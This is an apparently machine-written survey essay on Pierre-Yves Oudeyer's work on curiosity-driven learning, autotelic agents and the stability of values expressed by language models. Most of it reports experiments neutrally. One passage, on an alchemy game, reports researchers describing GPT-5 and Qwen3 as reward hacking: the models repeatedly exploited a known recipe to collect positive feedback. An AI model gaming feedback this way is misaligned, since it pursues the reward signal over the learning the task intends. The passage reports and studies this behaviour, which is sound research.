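# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer on curiosity-driven agents and the stability of values in language models

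## Oudeyer's career and his theory of curiosity, tested in robots and people

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (born 1977) is a French computer scientist who studies how children and machines learn when nobody sets them a task. He worked at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris from 1999 to 2007. Since 2008 he has headed the Flowers team in Bordeaux at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. According to his *Short Bio*, the team has more than 25 people, and he spent time at Microsoft Research in Montreal in 2021–22. Flowers builds robots and software that learn out of curiosity and runs experiments with children and adults. More recently, it has also worked with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

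Oudeyer first studied how a community could come to share a set of speech sounds before it has any language in which to agree on one, the subject of his doctoral thesis (2003) and his book *Self-Organization in the Evolution of Speech* (2006). In his simulations, agents babble and hear each other, and each has a network linking the sounds it hears to the movements that produce them. The group settles on a small shared set of distinct sounds, although nobody programmed it to communicate. His team also designed Poppy, a family of open-source robot kits that by Oudeyer's count more than 30,000 children have used, and Ergo-Robots, an installation of curious robots at the Fondation Cartier in Paris in 2011–12.

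His best-known claim is that curiosity draws people to activities they are currently getting better at, and that they lose interest when they stop improving. He calls this the learning progress hypothesis, and it began as a way to program robots.

### Learning progress among other motives

Intrinsic motivation is the drive to do something for its own sake. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), Oudeyer and Kaplan use homework to show how it differs from internal motivation. A child who works to escape punishment has an external motive. A child who works in the hope of a good job later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who enjoys the maths problem as much as a video game is intrinsically motivated.

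Psychologists had written about this drive for decades. Daniel Berlyne observed in 1960 that people find situations of intermediate novelty the most rewarding, and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of "flow" located the pleasure in challenges slightly above one's present skill. But a programmer needs a formula for "novelty" or "challenge" before a robot can seek it, and these theories were little help with that. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that the psychological accounts were not operational and were sometimes inconsistent, and they drew up a typology of formulas to use instead. They framed it in terms of reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training in which actions that earn reward become more likely. Here the learner computes its own reward from its experience.

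The typology has three classes. Knowledge-based formulas compare what the learner predicted with what happened. They include rewards for novelty, meaning situations the learner has rarely met or predicts badly, and for surprise, meaning events that break a confident expectation. Competence-based formulas compare a goal the learner set itself with what it achieved. They later became the basis of Oudeyer's autotelic agents, which generate, select and pursue their own goals. Morphological formulas reward patterns in the present stream of sensations, such as two sensors that vary together, without using past experience.

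Learning progress can appear in either of the first two classes, as a fall in prediction error or as a rise in success. Novelty and surprise depend on how wrong the learner is now, while learning progress depends on how fast its errors are shrinking. This difference matters for a robot in an ordinary room. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe a robot that seeks the largest prediction errors and discovers that it can run fast into a wall. It keeps doing so because it doesn't know its own body or the wall exactly enough to predict the bounce. It would get stuck watching television static in the same way.

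Jürgen Schmidhuber had already rewarded a program for reducing its errors, but in a simulated grid world where two situations were either identical or different. A real robot never meets exactly the same situation twice. It also switches between activities, which makes the simplest measure of progress misleading. If the robot compares its latest errors with those from a minute ago, it will record a large but false improvement whenever it switches from a hard activity to an easy one, and it will learn to keep switching.

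### How Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity works

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner called their solution Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC). The robot measures progress separately for each kind of situation, and it works out the kinds for itself. It repeats this cycle:

1. Given what its sensors register and the action it is about to take, the robot predicts what its sensors will register next.
2. It acts, compares the prediction with the result, and stores the squared error in a list for the region of situations it was in.
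3. When a region holds more than a set number of examples, the robot splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as alike as possible. Each half gets its own predictor and inherits the old list of errors.
4. For each region it estimates learning progress from that region's list alone:

$$\text{learning progress} = \text{earlier mean error} - \text{recent mean error}$$

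5. It draws up a list of possible next actions, finds the region that each would lead into, and takes the action whose region has the highest learning progress. Some of the time (typically 35 percent) it acts at random instead, so that it keeps sampling regions it has neglected.

The means in step 4 each average about 25 errors and are taken 15 errors apart, so one lucky guess does not count as progress. The authors also had the robot maximise only its next reward, rather than the sum of future rewards as a full reinforcement learner would. They wanted to study the progress measure without the complications of a planning method.

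An invented example shows the choice. Suppose a robot has split its world into three regions.

| Region | Earlier mean error | Recent mean error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, learnable | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B, mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C, random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The IAC robot picks A, the only region where its errors are falling. A robot that seeks high error picks C, which has the largest number in the "recent" column, 0.90. Nothing it does there reduces the error, so it keeps picking C and leaves only by chance. The IAC robot eventually leaves A. Once its error there stops falling, its progress drops to zero, and any region where a few random tries have begun to reduce its error becomes more attractive.

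The 2007 paper first tests this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shares a room with a toy and tries to predict its distance from the toy. The robot can emit sounds in three bands of pitch. One band makes the toy jump to the robot, so the distance is trivial to predict. Another makes the toy stand still, so the distance depends on the wheel speeds and takes some learning to predict. The third makes the toy wander at random. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the easy band and later moved to the harder one. It rarely used the random band.

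In this test, the researchers compared the IAC robot with two controls, one that always chose the action with the largest expected error and one that chose at random. They scored each robot on how well it predicted the toy in the harder band, the only part of the world with anything interesting to learn. The random robot led at first, because the IAC robot was still exploring the easy sounds and the error-seeking robot was making no useful progress. But over 100 repetitions, the IAC robot reached its final level about 2.6 times faster than the random one, with a slightly lower error.

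### The Playground Experiment

For the second test the team used a real robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat. It had toys around it that it could bite, bash with a leg, or only look at. It could not walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, and swing a leg. Five numbers set the angles, depth and strength of these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it had a toy in view, something in its mouth, or something swinging in front of it. The robot started with no information about how the sensors related to the movements, and most random actions had no effect.

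In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began with random movement. It then stopped biting and bashing and only looked around. Next it spent a period biting in every direction, mostly at empty air, and a period of equally aimless bashing. After that it moved its head in a narrow range around one toy, so that the toy went in and out of view. Then it repeatedly bit the toy that could be bitten, and finally it bashed the one that could be bashed.

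Each run of the real robot took most of a day, so they ran it only "several times" (they give no exact count). To get statistics, they recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran IAC 200 times in the model. The full sequence (looking first, then aimless biting before well-aimed biting, and aimless bashing before well-aimed bashing) appeared in 34 percent of the runs. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and of repeated successful bashing in 78 percent. In some runs, bashing came before biting, or well-aimed bashing appeared almost at once.

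The play mat experiment had no control robots. The random and error-seeking robots were part of the earlier simulation. The authors reason that a random robot would show flat curves with no stages, which is surely right, but a robot that sought novelty might well have gone through stages too, and nobody tested this. The order of the stages also partly reflects the engineers' choices. Looking has two adjustable numbers, biting three and bashing four, and the authors point out that focused activity tended to appear in that order. The toys carried visual tags, and everything on the mat returned to rest before each new action, which made the world much easier to learn.

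A version with a social partner gave similar results. In *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking in the self-organization of cognitive development*, Oudeyer describes a setup with an elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit, and a second, "adult" robot that imitated the learner's sounds when the learner looked at it and vocalised. The learner typically began with unorganised babbling, then tried one movement at a time, then aimed movements at the wrong things, such as vocalising at the elephant. After that it bit the elephant, hit the toy and finally vocalised to the adult.

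The experiment shows that one drive, a body and a set of objects can produce ordered stages with no timetable written in advance, so stages in children may not require an inborn schedule. The variety between runs is also suggestive, since most infants sit before they crawl but some crawl first. But many mechanisms could produce the same order of events, and the experiment had no infant data to fit, so it cannot show that children compute anything like learning progress. The authors write that the system "is not a model of human development" and call it a tool for thinking. They do not believe that a drive for progress could be a child's only motive.

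Oudeyer and the developmental psychologist Linda Smith applied the idea to evolution in *How Evolution may work through Curiosity-driven Developmental Process* (2016). They argued that if curiosity and a body can generate ordered stages by themselves, then genes do not have to specify each stage, and evolution can build on structures that development produces anyway, perhaps including the beginnings of language. Their main evidence was the same kind of robot experiment, so the argument has the same limits.

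### A test on people

Evidence about people came from a long collaboration with Jacqueline Gottlieb, a neuroscientist at Columbia University. In 2015 Adrien Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb found that the more curious people were about the answer to a trivia question, the sooner they looked at the place where it would appear. Researchers can therefore use gaze to measure curiosity without asking people about it, but gaze does not reveal where the curiosity comes from. When Oudeyer, Lopes and colleagues described a joint project with Gottlieb's laboratory in 2016, they still listed as an open question which features of a situation stimulate human curiosity.

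The most direct test followed five years later, in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 400 people online and kept 382, dropping those who seemed to be clicking the same answer throughout. The participants played a guessing game with four families of monsters. On each turn they saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether they were right. In the easiest family, one visible feature varied and determined the answer. In the second, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the computer drew the answer at random every time. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants had 250 turns on which they could choose any family they liked.

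The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 only to choose what they liked. The people expecting a test spent 37 percent of their turns on the family that nobody could learn, while the others leaned towards the easiest one. Still, 52 people in the free group mastered all three learnable families without anyone asking them to, compared with 88 in the test group.

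To find out what drove the choices, the team fitted a formula to each person. Every family gets a value on every turn:

$$U = w_{PC} \times PC + w_{LP} \times LP$$

*PC* is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with that family, and *LP* is the difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The higher a family's value, the more likely the person is to choose it. The two weights represent how much the person cares about each quantity, and they can be negative. The team compared this formula with simpler ones based on only *PC*, only *LP*, or chance, using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The combined formula averaged 492, against 693 for chance, and was the best for 71 percent of the people expecting a test and 74 percent of the others.

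So recent improvement helps to predict what people choose next, even after accounting for how well they are doing. This supports the hypothesis in a way the robots could not, but less strongly than the paper's title suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a spread of more than 0.6. Many people must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to turn away from the families where their performance was changing. The formula fits these people better too, although their choices don't suggest a drive towards progress.

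Ten and colleagues also identified people whose choices depended mostly on progress and people who mostly sought a low success rate. As the theory predicts, 64 percent of the progress-driven people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of the difficulty-seekers, who spent more of their turns on the random one. However, the researchers sorted people by the same choices they then used to explain the learning, so the result cannot show whether following progress caused the learning or the reverse. Someone who happens to stay with the third family and gets better at it will look progress-driven afterwards.

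The 2021 study calculated *LP* from the absolute value of the change in performance, so getting worse counts as much as getting better, and changes due to luck count as progress. For a person guessing at 50 percent on the random family, the average *LP* works out to about 0.14, when a perfect measure would give zero.

### Rival accounts

Taking the absolute value still helps when a robot forgets what it has learned. Suppose the robot in the invented example starts to forget region B, and its error there climbs from 0.05 to 0.25. The original formula gives −0.20, so the robot avoids B just when it needs practice. The absolute value gives 0.20, so the robot returns to B. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, make the general case for this version and call for new experiments to distinguish between interpretations of learning progress. *The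 Curious U* (2025), a review of theories of curiosity, likewise finds no agreed mechanism behind the term. This lack of agreement is a problem for the theory because a hypothesis with several formulas is hard to refute.

The older rival theories do not use any measure of change. George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Some findings from Gottlieb's own laboratory fit this at least as well as they fit learning progress. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* (2024) describes a brain-imaging study in which people looked at distorted pictures of animals and objects. The less clearly activity in the visual areas distinguished animals from objects, the more curious people said they were. That is a response to uncertainty in the moment and does not require a history of improvement.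 The same article describes Celeste Kidd's 2012 finding that babies of seven to eight months look longest at moderately predictable scenes. Both learning progress and the preference for intermediate novelty that Berlyne proposed would explain this.

When researchers have tested novelty and learning progress together, both have affected what people explore. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People stayed longer where they were learning faster, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. According to Scientific American, a 2024 study of more than 100 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game found the same two influences. The effect of learning progress has therefore appeared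 outside the monster game, including in children.

Information gain is the most serious competitor to learning progress. It rewards an agent for how much each observation changes its model of the world. In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in a wide range of artificial environments. They scored each agent on how quickly it found every location, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it kept visiting locations. Information gain was usually best on the first two scores and novelty on the third, and a mixture of the two came close to the best possible everywhere. The study shows that information gain is a strong alternative, but not that learning progress does worse, since learning progress was not among the six rewards. It also shows that the ranking of curiosity rewards depends heavily on the environment, which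 is a reason for caution about any result from a single play mat or game.

The latest work on infants does not settle the matter either. Poli and colleagues tested how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explore, then built similar curiosity into neural networks that chose among 20 tasks under brain-like physical constraints. The networks came to resemble the adult brain's architecture in several respects. In a blog post on the study, *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, Bownds (2026) cautions that reproducing selected properties of the brain does not show that infant brains develop by the same algorithm. Lucca and Sen (2026) note that there is little direct evidence, especially from early childhood, that satisfying curiosity is rewarding in itself, a premise all these theories share.

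Oudeyer's theory has one clear success against the simplest rival, the search for large errors, which fails on anything random. Information gain also handles randomness. Once an agent has worked out that the fourth monster family is random, it has nothing more to learn about it, and its reward falls to zero. To separate the two theories, an experimenter would need a task on which people's beliefs keep changing while their scores don't, such as a puzzle that they can solve only after ruling out many wrong rules. Information gain predicts that they will keep working on it, while learning progress, measured by scores, predicts that they will give up.

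## Experiments with artificial agents that choose their own goals

The AIBO robot on the play mat chose its movements by how fast its predictions were improving. That works for a robot with five numbers to set. A robot arm may have 32 numbers to set, and most combinations just wave the arm through empty air. The robot can learn to predict those results perfectly and still be unable to do anything useful. So from about 2010, Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer had robots first choose a result, such as a ball ending up on the left, and then look for a movement that produces it. They redefined learning progress as improvement in reaching such goals.

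This is the competence-based kind of curiosity in Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology, and an agent that has it is autotelic. The agent's own choices determine the order in which it practises. Researchers call this automatic curriculum learning.

### The goal exploration loop

Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, set out the general method and tried it on a humanoid robot. In their scheme a goal is a scoring function that the robot can apply to any movement it has ever made. The goal can be a place to reach, or something more elaborate, like moving a ball to a target while staying away from the walls and using little energy. In the robot experiment, each goal was a path for one object to follow, and the robot repeated this loop:

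1. It picks an object to practise with, usually one on which it has recently made progress, and a random path for that object as the goal.
2. It searches its memory for the past movement whose result came closest to the goal, and alters that movement slightly.
3. It makes the movement and records what every object did, including those it was not aiming at.
4. It measures how far the result *o* was from the goal *g*, and compares this with the result *o′* of its most similar earlier attempt:

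$$\text{learning progress} = \lVert g - o' \rVert - \lVert g - o \rVert$$

5. It updates the object's average progress and stores the whole record for use with other goals.

The records from step 3 make the method efficient. A robot that tries to push a ball right but pushes it left has still recorded one way to push a ball left. This reuse of failures is called hindsight learning, and a program-writing system described below also uses it.

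The robot's arm could reach two joysticks, only one of which controlled anything. That joystick steered a toy robot that could hit a tennis ball, and the ball set off lights and sounds. The robot with the arm also tracked eight things it could not affect, two of which moved at random. Each run consisted of 5,000 five-second movements.

Robots that moved at random explored the space around the hand well and almost nothing else. Robots that always set goals for the ball did no better, because they kept aiming at the ball before they could work a joystick. A practice schedule written by hand succeeded in some runs but not others. Only the robots that chose among all the objects discovered the lights and sounds, because practice with one object sometimes led to discoveries about another. Aiming for hand positions almost never moved the useful joystick, but aiming for the useless joystick moved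 the useful one about 5 percent of the time. Aiming for the useful joystick then moved the toy robot about 15 percent of the time.

This is good evidence for practising many goals and reusing the results, but much weaker evidence for choosing them by learning progress. Robots that chose their objects by progress explored about as well as robots that chose at random, though with three runs per group, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference. In the longer journal version of 2022, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues added a simulated arm and a Minecraft world, and acknowledged that random choice can do surprisingly well, especially when the agent can learn to control every object.

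The same search method can be used for automated discovery. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues searched for diverse outcomes in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed local rules. They found rules under which compact patterns form, move, react to obstacles and hold together.

### Goals made of words

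The robot could only choose goals that its engineers had given it a way to represent, in this case paths of objects. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, saw this as a general weakness of autotelic agents. The agents' goals were concrete and mostly resembled things they had already experienced, whereas a child can decide to build a castle for a dragon.

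Their remedy comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that many mental skills begin as exchanges between a child and other people. A parent describes what the child is doing, suggests a plan or directs the child's attention. The child later says such things aloud to itself, and eventually says them silently. Colas and colleagues want artificial agents to go through something similar, in two stages. An agent first learns from the language it hears. If people keep asking it to grasp red things, its network learns to represent redness, and it can then combine "red" with other instructions it knows. Later it learns to produce its own language, including descriptions, plans and new goals.

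One argument for using language is that sentences are easier to recombine than bodily experiences. Another is that language conveys a culture's judgements about what is worth doing, which helps an agent choose among endless possible goals. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that a culture can also lead its learners away from the truth, as when belief in an Earth-centred universe misled astronomers.

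IMAGINE, a system that Colas and colleagues built in 2020, is their main example of an agent inventing goals. The agent receives descriptions of what it has done in a simulated playroom and recombines the phrases to make new goals. An agent that has learned "feed the plant" and "grasp the cat" could come up with "feed the cat" without ever having seen it happen. The attempt may fail, because cats and plants need different things, but bringing supplies to the cat is a sensible start. Agents that imagined such goals explored in a more structured way, interacted more with objects, and generalised better to instructions they had not practised.

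So language can take an agent beyond its past experience, at least within the limits of its vocabulary. The claim that agents need language to do this is still a conjecture. Colas and colleagues support it with theories of the human mind, but they acknowledge that animals and infants who cannot speak already show complex thought.

LLMs removed the limit on vocabulary. In LMA3, a later system by Colas, Oudeyer and others for text-based worlds, an LLM proposes the goals and judges whether the agent has reached them. But any mistake in the LLM's judgement becomes a mistake in what the agent learns.

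### What the team thought language models were missing

From this developmental point of view, an LLM trained only on text has absorbed a great deal of culture but missed most other parts of a child's development. It lacks grounding, meaning that its words are not tied to the results of acting in an environment. It pursues the goals users give it and has none of its own. It also lacks metacognition, so it does not track what it can do or how fast it is improving.

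In 2023, Thomas Carta, Oudeyer and others published GLAM, a method for grounding an LLM in an interactive text world. Earlier agents mostly used an LLM as a fixed adviser that suggested actions and did not learn from the results. GLAM used reinforcement learning to update the LLM according to whether its actions succeeded. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained this way generalised remarkably well across tasks stated in language but had no way to navigate a very large set of goals. GLAM is now mainly of historical interest because training LLM agents by reinforcement learning has become common.

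MAGELLAN was the team's attempt to give an agent metacognition. To choose goals by learning progress, an agent has to estimate how likely it is to succeed at each goal now and how likely it was a while ago. It can do this by repeatedly testing itself if there are a dozen goals, but not if there are tens of thousands. If it updates only the estimate for the goal it has just practised, its other estimates won't reflect that learning to grow one animal helps with growing another. Programmers had usually dealt with this by grouping the goals by hand.

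Gaven and colleagues trained a second copy of the agent's own LLM to predict success. It reads the text of a goal, and a small network on top of it turns the result into a probability, *C*. The system trains this predictor on the agent's recent successes and failures and keeps older versions of it, so that it can compute

$$\text{learning progress}(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

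for any goal *g*, practised or not. The agent then picks goals in proportion to this number, with some random choices, which fall from all of them at the start to a fifth. The trick is that the LLM learns to represent similar goals in similar ways. If the agent manages to grow a cow, its predicted success with a sheep goes up too. The predictor worked poorly when the researchers froze the LLM and trained only the small network on top.

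They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text world where an agent needs water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. A goal is an instruction plus a starting scene, and most scenes lack something the instruction requires. Of the 25,000 goals in the main test, 80 percent were impossible and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. An agent that picked goals uniformly at random would practise those about once in a thousand tries.

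The researchers trained a small LLM agent with 248 million parameters for 500,000 episodes, eight times with each method. They compared MAGELLAN with a method that chose goals evenly, one that kept a separate success record for each goal, and one that kept a record for each of several groups of goals that experts had drawn up. The method with expert groups learned fastest, but it had a great advantage because the experts had put all the impossible goals in a group of their own. Among the methods without such help, only MAGELLAN reached 90 percent success in every category.

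The researchers also checked how well each method predicted success on goals the agent had never practised. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Record per goal | Record per expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
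| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The record-per-goal method gets a perfect score in the carnivore row only because it assumes zero success on anything new and its agents never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN's 0.30 in the same row matters more, because an agent most needs good estimates for the hardest and rarest goals.

In a last test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. If the agent was in the middle of learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept learning about as well as it did with the expert groups. If the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and an agent using the expert groups found something learnable sooner.

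I'd call this metacognition only in a narrow sense: the system predicts its own success and notices when the prediction changes.

MAGELLAN's metacognition also concerns only a list of goals that the researchers supplied. The agent selects from the list without adding to it, so MAGELLAN does not show where an LLM's own goals would come from. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their results to real-world learning because the model was small and the setting was controlled.

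### Programs that make their own problems

Code suits systems that invent their own problems because a computer can check the answers. In *Open-ended generation of diverse solvable coding problems with autotelic generative models*, Oudeyer describes ACES (2024), which generates programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short test that returns "true" only for a correct answer. ACES picks a combination of skills as its goal, such as recursion and set operations, and an LLM writes a puzzle that requires them. The system checks that the puzzle has a working solution and uses another LLM's attempts to measure its difficulty. By the team's own measures, ACES produced a more diverse collection of puzzles than the methods they compared it with. Models' scores on the collection also correlated closely with their scores on a good human-made benchmark that had not leaked into their training data.

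SOAR also trains the model on what it produces. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. For each puzzle, an LLM writes 3,000 Python programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones. Most of the programs fail, but a program that produces the wrong grids is still a correct answer to a different puzzle, the one whose solution is those grids. SOAR relabels failures in this way, as in the earlier example of the robot and the ball. It then trains the LLM on a selection of them along with the successes, and repeats the process.

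After four rounds on the training puzzles and two on the test puzzles, without seeing the test answers, the smallest model's score rose from 14.25 to 36.25 percent and the best single model's from 26.25 to 45.5 percent. Pooling the programs of all five models gave 52 percent, the figure in the paper's abstract. That was a strong result for openly available models in July 2025, but it does not show the current state of the art on ARC. Pourcel and colleagues compare it with the results of larger commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.25 percent, but those models had one attempt per puzzle, while SOAR had thousands.

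In a test on the training puzzles with one mid-sized model, most of the gain came from training on correct programs rather than relabelled failures. The untrained model solved 29.3 percent of the puzzles. Training only on correct programs raised this to 34.7 percent, and the best mixture with relabelled programs raised it to 36.5 percent. A random selection of relabelled programs did worse than correct programs alone, at 32.4 percent.

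SOAR also doesn't choose what to work on. It spends the same effort on every puzzle, including those it has already solved, and Pourcel and colleagues suggest moving effort from the solved puzzles to harder ones. A learning-progress rule would be a natural way to do this. SOAR's gains shrank from round to round, and the researchers suspect that its programs were becoming too similar.

### Letting language models choose

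In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested what ordinary LLMs do when they are free to pick their own goals, which none of the systems above shows. They used a game from an earlier study that Oudeyer co-authored. On each of 144 turns, players acting as apprentice alchemists choose one of six potions to brew, guess the two or four ingredients in its recipe, in order, and learn whether the guess worked. Some recipes contain others, so learning an easy potion can help with a hard one. After the last turn, players take a surprise test on all six potions.

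The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played a text version 50 times. One model, Centaur, is an LLM trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.

| | Success while choosing freely | Success on the surprise test | Chose the same potion again | Variety of goals (maximum 1.79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.51 |
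| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. Its median test score was 0.17, the score for knowing one potion out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, usually without finding its recipe. Human players switched between potions, failed more often and learned more.

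Molinaro and colleagues say that GPT-5 and Qwen3 were reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, since nobody had told the models to learn all the recipes, and brewing a potion that works is a reasonable interpretation of an alchemist's job. But most people learned several recipes without being told to, and this difference between the people and the models is close to what Oudeyer means by intrinsic motivation.

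Gemini 2.5 Pro explored about as much as people did and learned every recipe almost perfectly, so a lack of broad exploration is clearly not built into LLMs as such. It still differed from people in other ways, and its 50 runs resembled each other more than the 175 people did. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only somewhat. GPT-5's test score rose to 0.32, but it repeated its potion even more often. Telling models to act like the human participants changed little.

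### Which of the limits still hold

The claim about grounding is the most dated. Agents now learn from the results of their actions in software, which is an environment, though not a physical one. The remaining part of the claim concerns bodies, and a text world like Little-Zoo cannot test that part, because everything in such a world is already words.

The evidence on goals is mixed and getting old. The newest model that Molinaro and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, which played the same on-screen game as the human participants and did not change the researchers' conclusions. The leading models of December 2026 are newer, and the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 shows that one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's.

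MAGELLAN shows that adding a metacognitive predictor helps a very small LLM, but not that a large one needs it. The researchers compared MAGELLAN with record-keeping methods, but not with asking a much larger model which goals it expected to get better at.

Small worlds are still useful for questions like these. In Little-Zoo, researchers know which goals are impossible, so they can measure exactly how wrong an agent's estimate is, which nobody can do for an agent working on the internet. The alchemy game is also easy to repeat with every new model, and it would be more informative if researchers told the model to expect a test. In the monster game of Ten and colleagues, people who expected a test spent more of their time on the difficult families. If GPT-5 or its successors responded by spreading their practice across all six potions, that would show that they can explore but don't do so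 by default. If they kept brewing the same potion, that would point to a more basic limit on their ability to explore.

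## Questionnaire experiments on the values language models express

Models differed widely from one another in the alchemy game. Grgur Kovač, Oudeyer and their colleagues found that a single model can also vary, expressing different values in different conversations. It may answer questions about its values differently after a chat about chess than after a chat about jokes.

By 2023 a number of researchers were giving LLMs psychology questionnaires and reporting the scores as the model's personality or values, as they would for a human participant. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues objected to this in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023). People's values change slowly, so a psychologist can learn something lasting about a person from a single sitting, but an LLM's scores might apply only to the sitting that produced them.

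### Questionnaires in unrelated contexts

Kovač and colleagues used three questionnaires. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the ten personal values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, tradition, achievement and power. Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module measures six dimensions on which cultures differ, such as individualism and indulgence. The third measures the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness.

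They gave these to a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, and each time changed something that ought not to matter:

- **The preceding chat.** GPT-4 played a human user and chatted with GPT-3.5 about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke.
- **The text format.** The question appeared as part of a chat, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX.
- **A paragraph of reading.** The question followed the opening of a Wikipedia article on classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.

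The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each question separately, so its earlier answers could not influence later ones. They also repeated every questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options, because the order can affect which option an LLM picks.

Chat topics and text formats changed the scores on all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions. The music paragraphs changed nine of the ten personal values (all but power) and four of the six cultural dimensions. These results are statistically significant, meaning that reshuffling the answer options would not explain them. A significant shift isn't necessarily large, though some were, such as the change in achievement between Python and C++. Some contexts are also more relevant than they look. Indulgence was higher after jokes than after grammar, and a person who has just been joking might answer the same way. The lower benevolence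 when the question came as C++ code is harder to justify.

The "superposition" in the title is a metaphor from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in several states at once until someone measures it. An LLM has learned from texts written from a huge number of viewpoints, and on this account a prompt brings out one of them. No prompt is neutral, because even the choice of language suggests a viewpoint. Murray Shanahan and colleagues had already made a similar proposal, describing LLMs as role-playing characters. A perspective in this sense doesn't have to belong to a character, though, since a machine-generated log file has one, and so does a program that thousands of people wrote.

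The metaphor is a good warning against treating an LLM as one person, but it doesn't predict much. Physicists can calculate how likely each result of a measurement is, but no one could work out from the metaphor that C++ will lower benevolence. The effect of the prompt's language is also hard to predict. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave OpenAI and Baidu models eight tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ. Switching between English and Chinese often changed the results, but it did not reliably shift them from one culture's pattern to the other's. In some cases the models paid more attention to context when prompted in English than in Chinese, the reverse of the human pattern.

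Kovač and colleagues also measured how well a prompt can change the expressed values on purpose. They called this perspective controllability:

$$C = \text{mean score on the targeted values} - \text{mean score on the others}$$

All scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model is told to value power and achievement, then scores 0.9 and 0.8 on those two and averages 0.35 on the other eight. Its controllability for that perspective is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50. Across 16 models, average controllability for personal values ranged from about zero, for several models that barely responded to the instruction, to 0.68 for GPT-3.5, whose answers also changed when no one was trying to steer them. GPT-4 reached 0.52. Cultural dimensions were harder to control, and no model scored above 0.28.

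### Whether simulated characters stay in character

Users want a model's answers to depend on some parts of the context. A model playing Gandalf should answer as Gandalf, even after a chat about chess. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) therefore studied value stability, the degree to which a model's expressed values stay the same when an unrelated part of the context changes.

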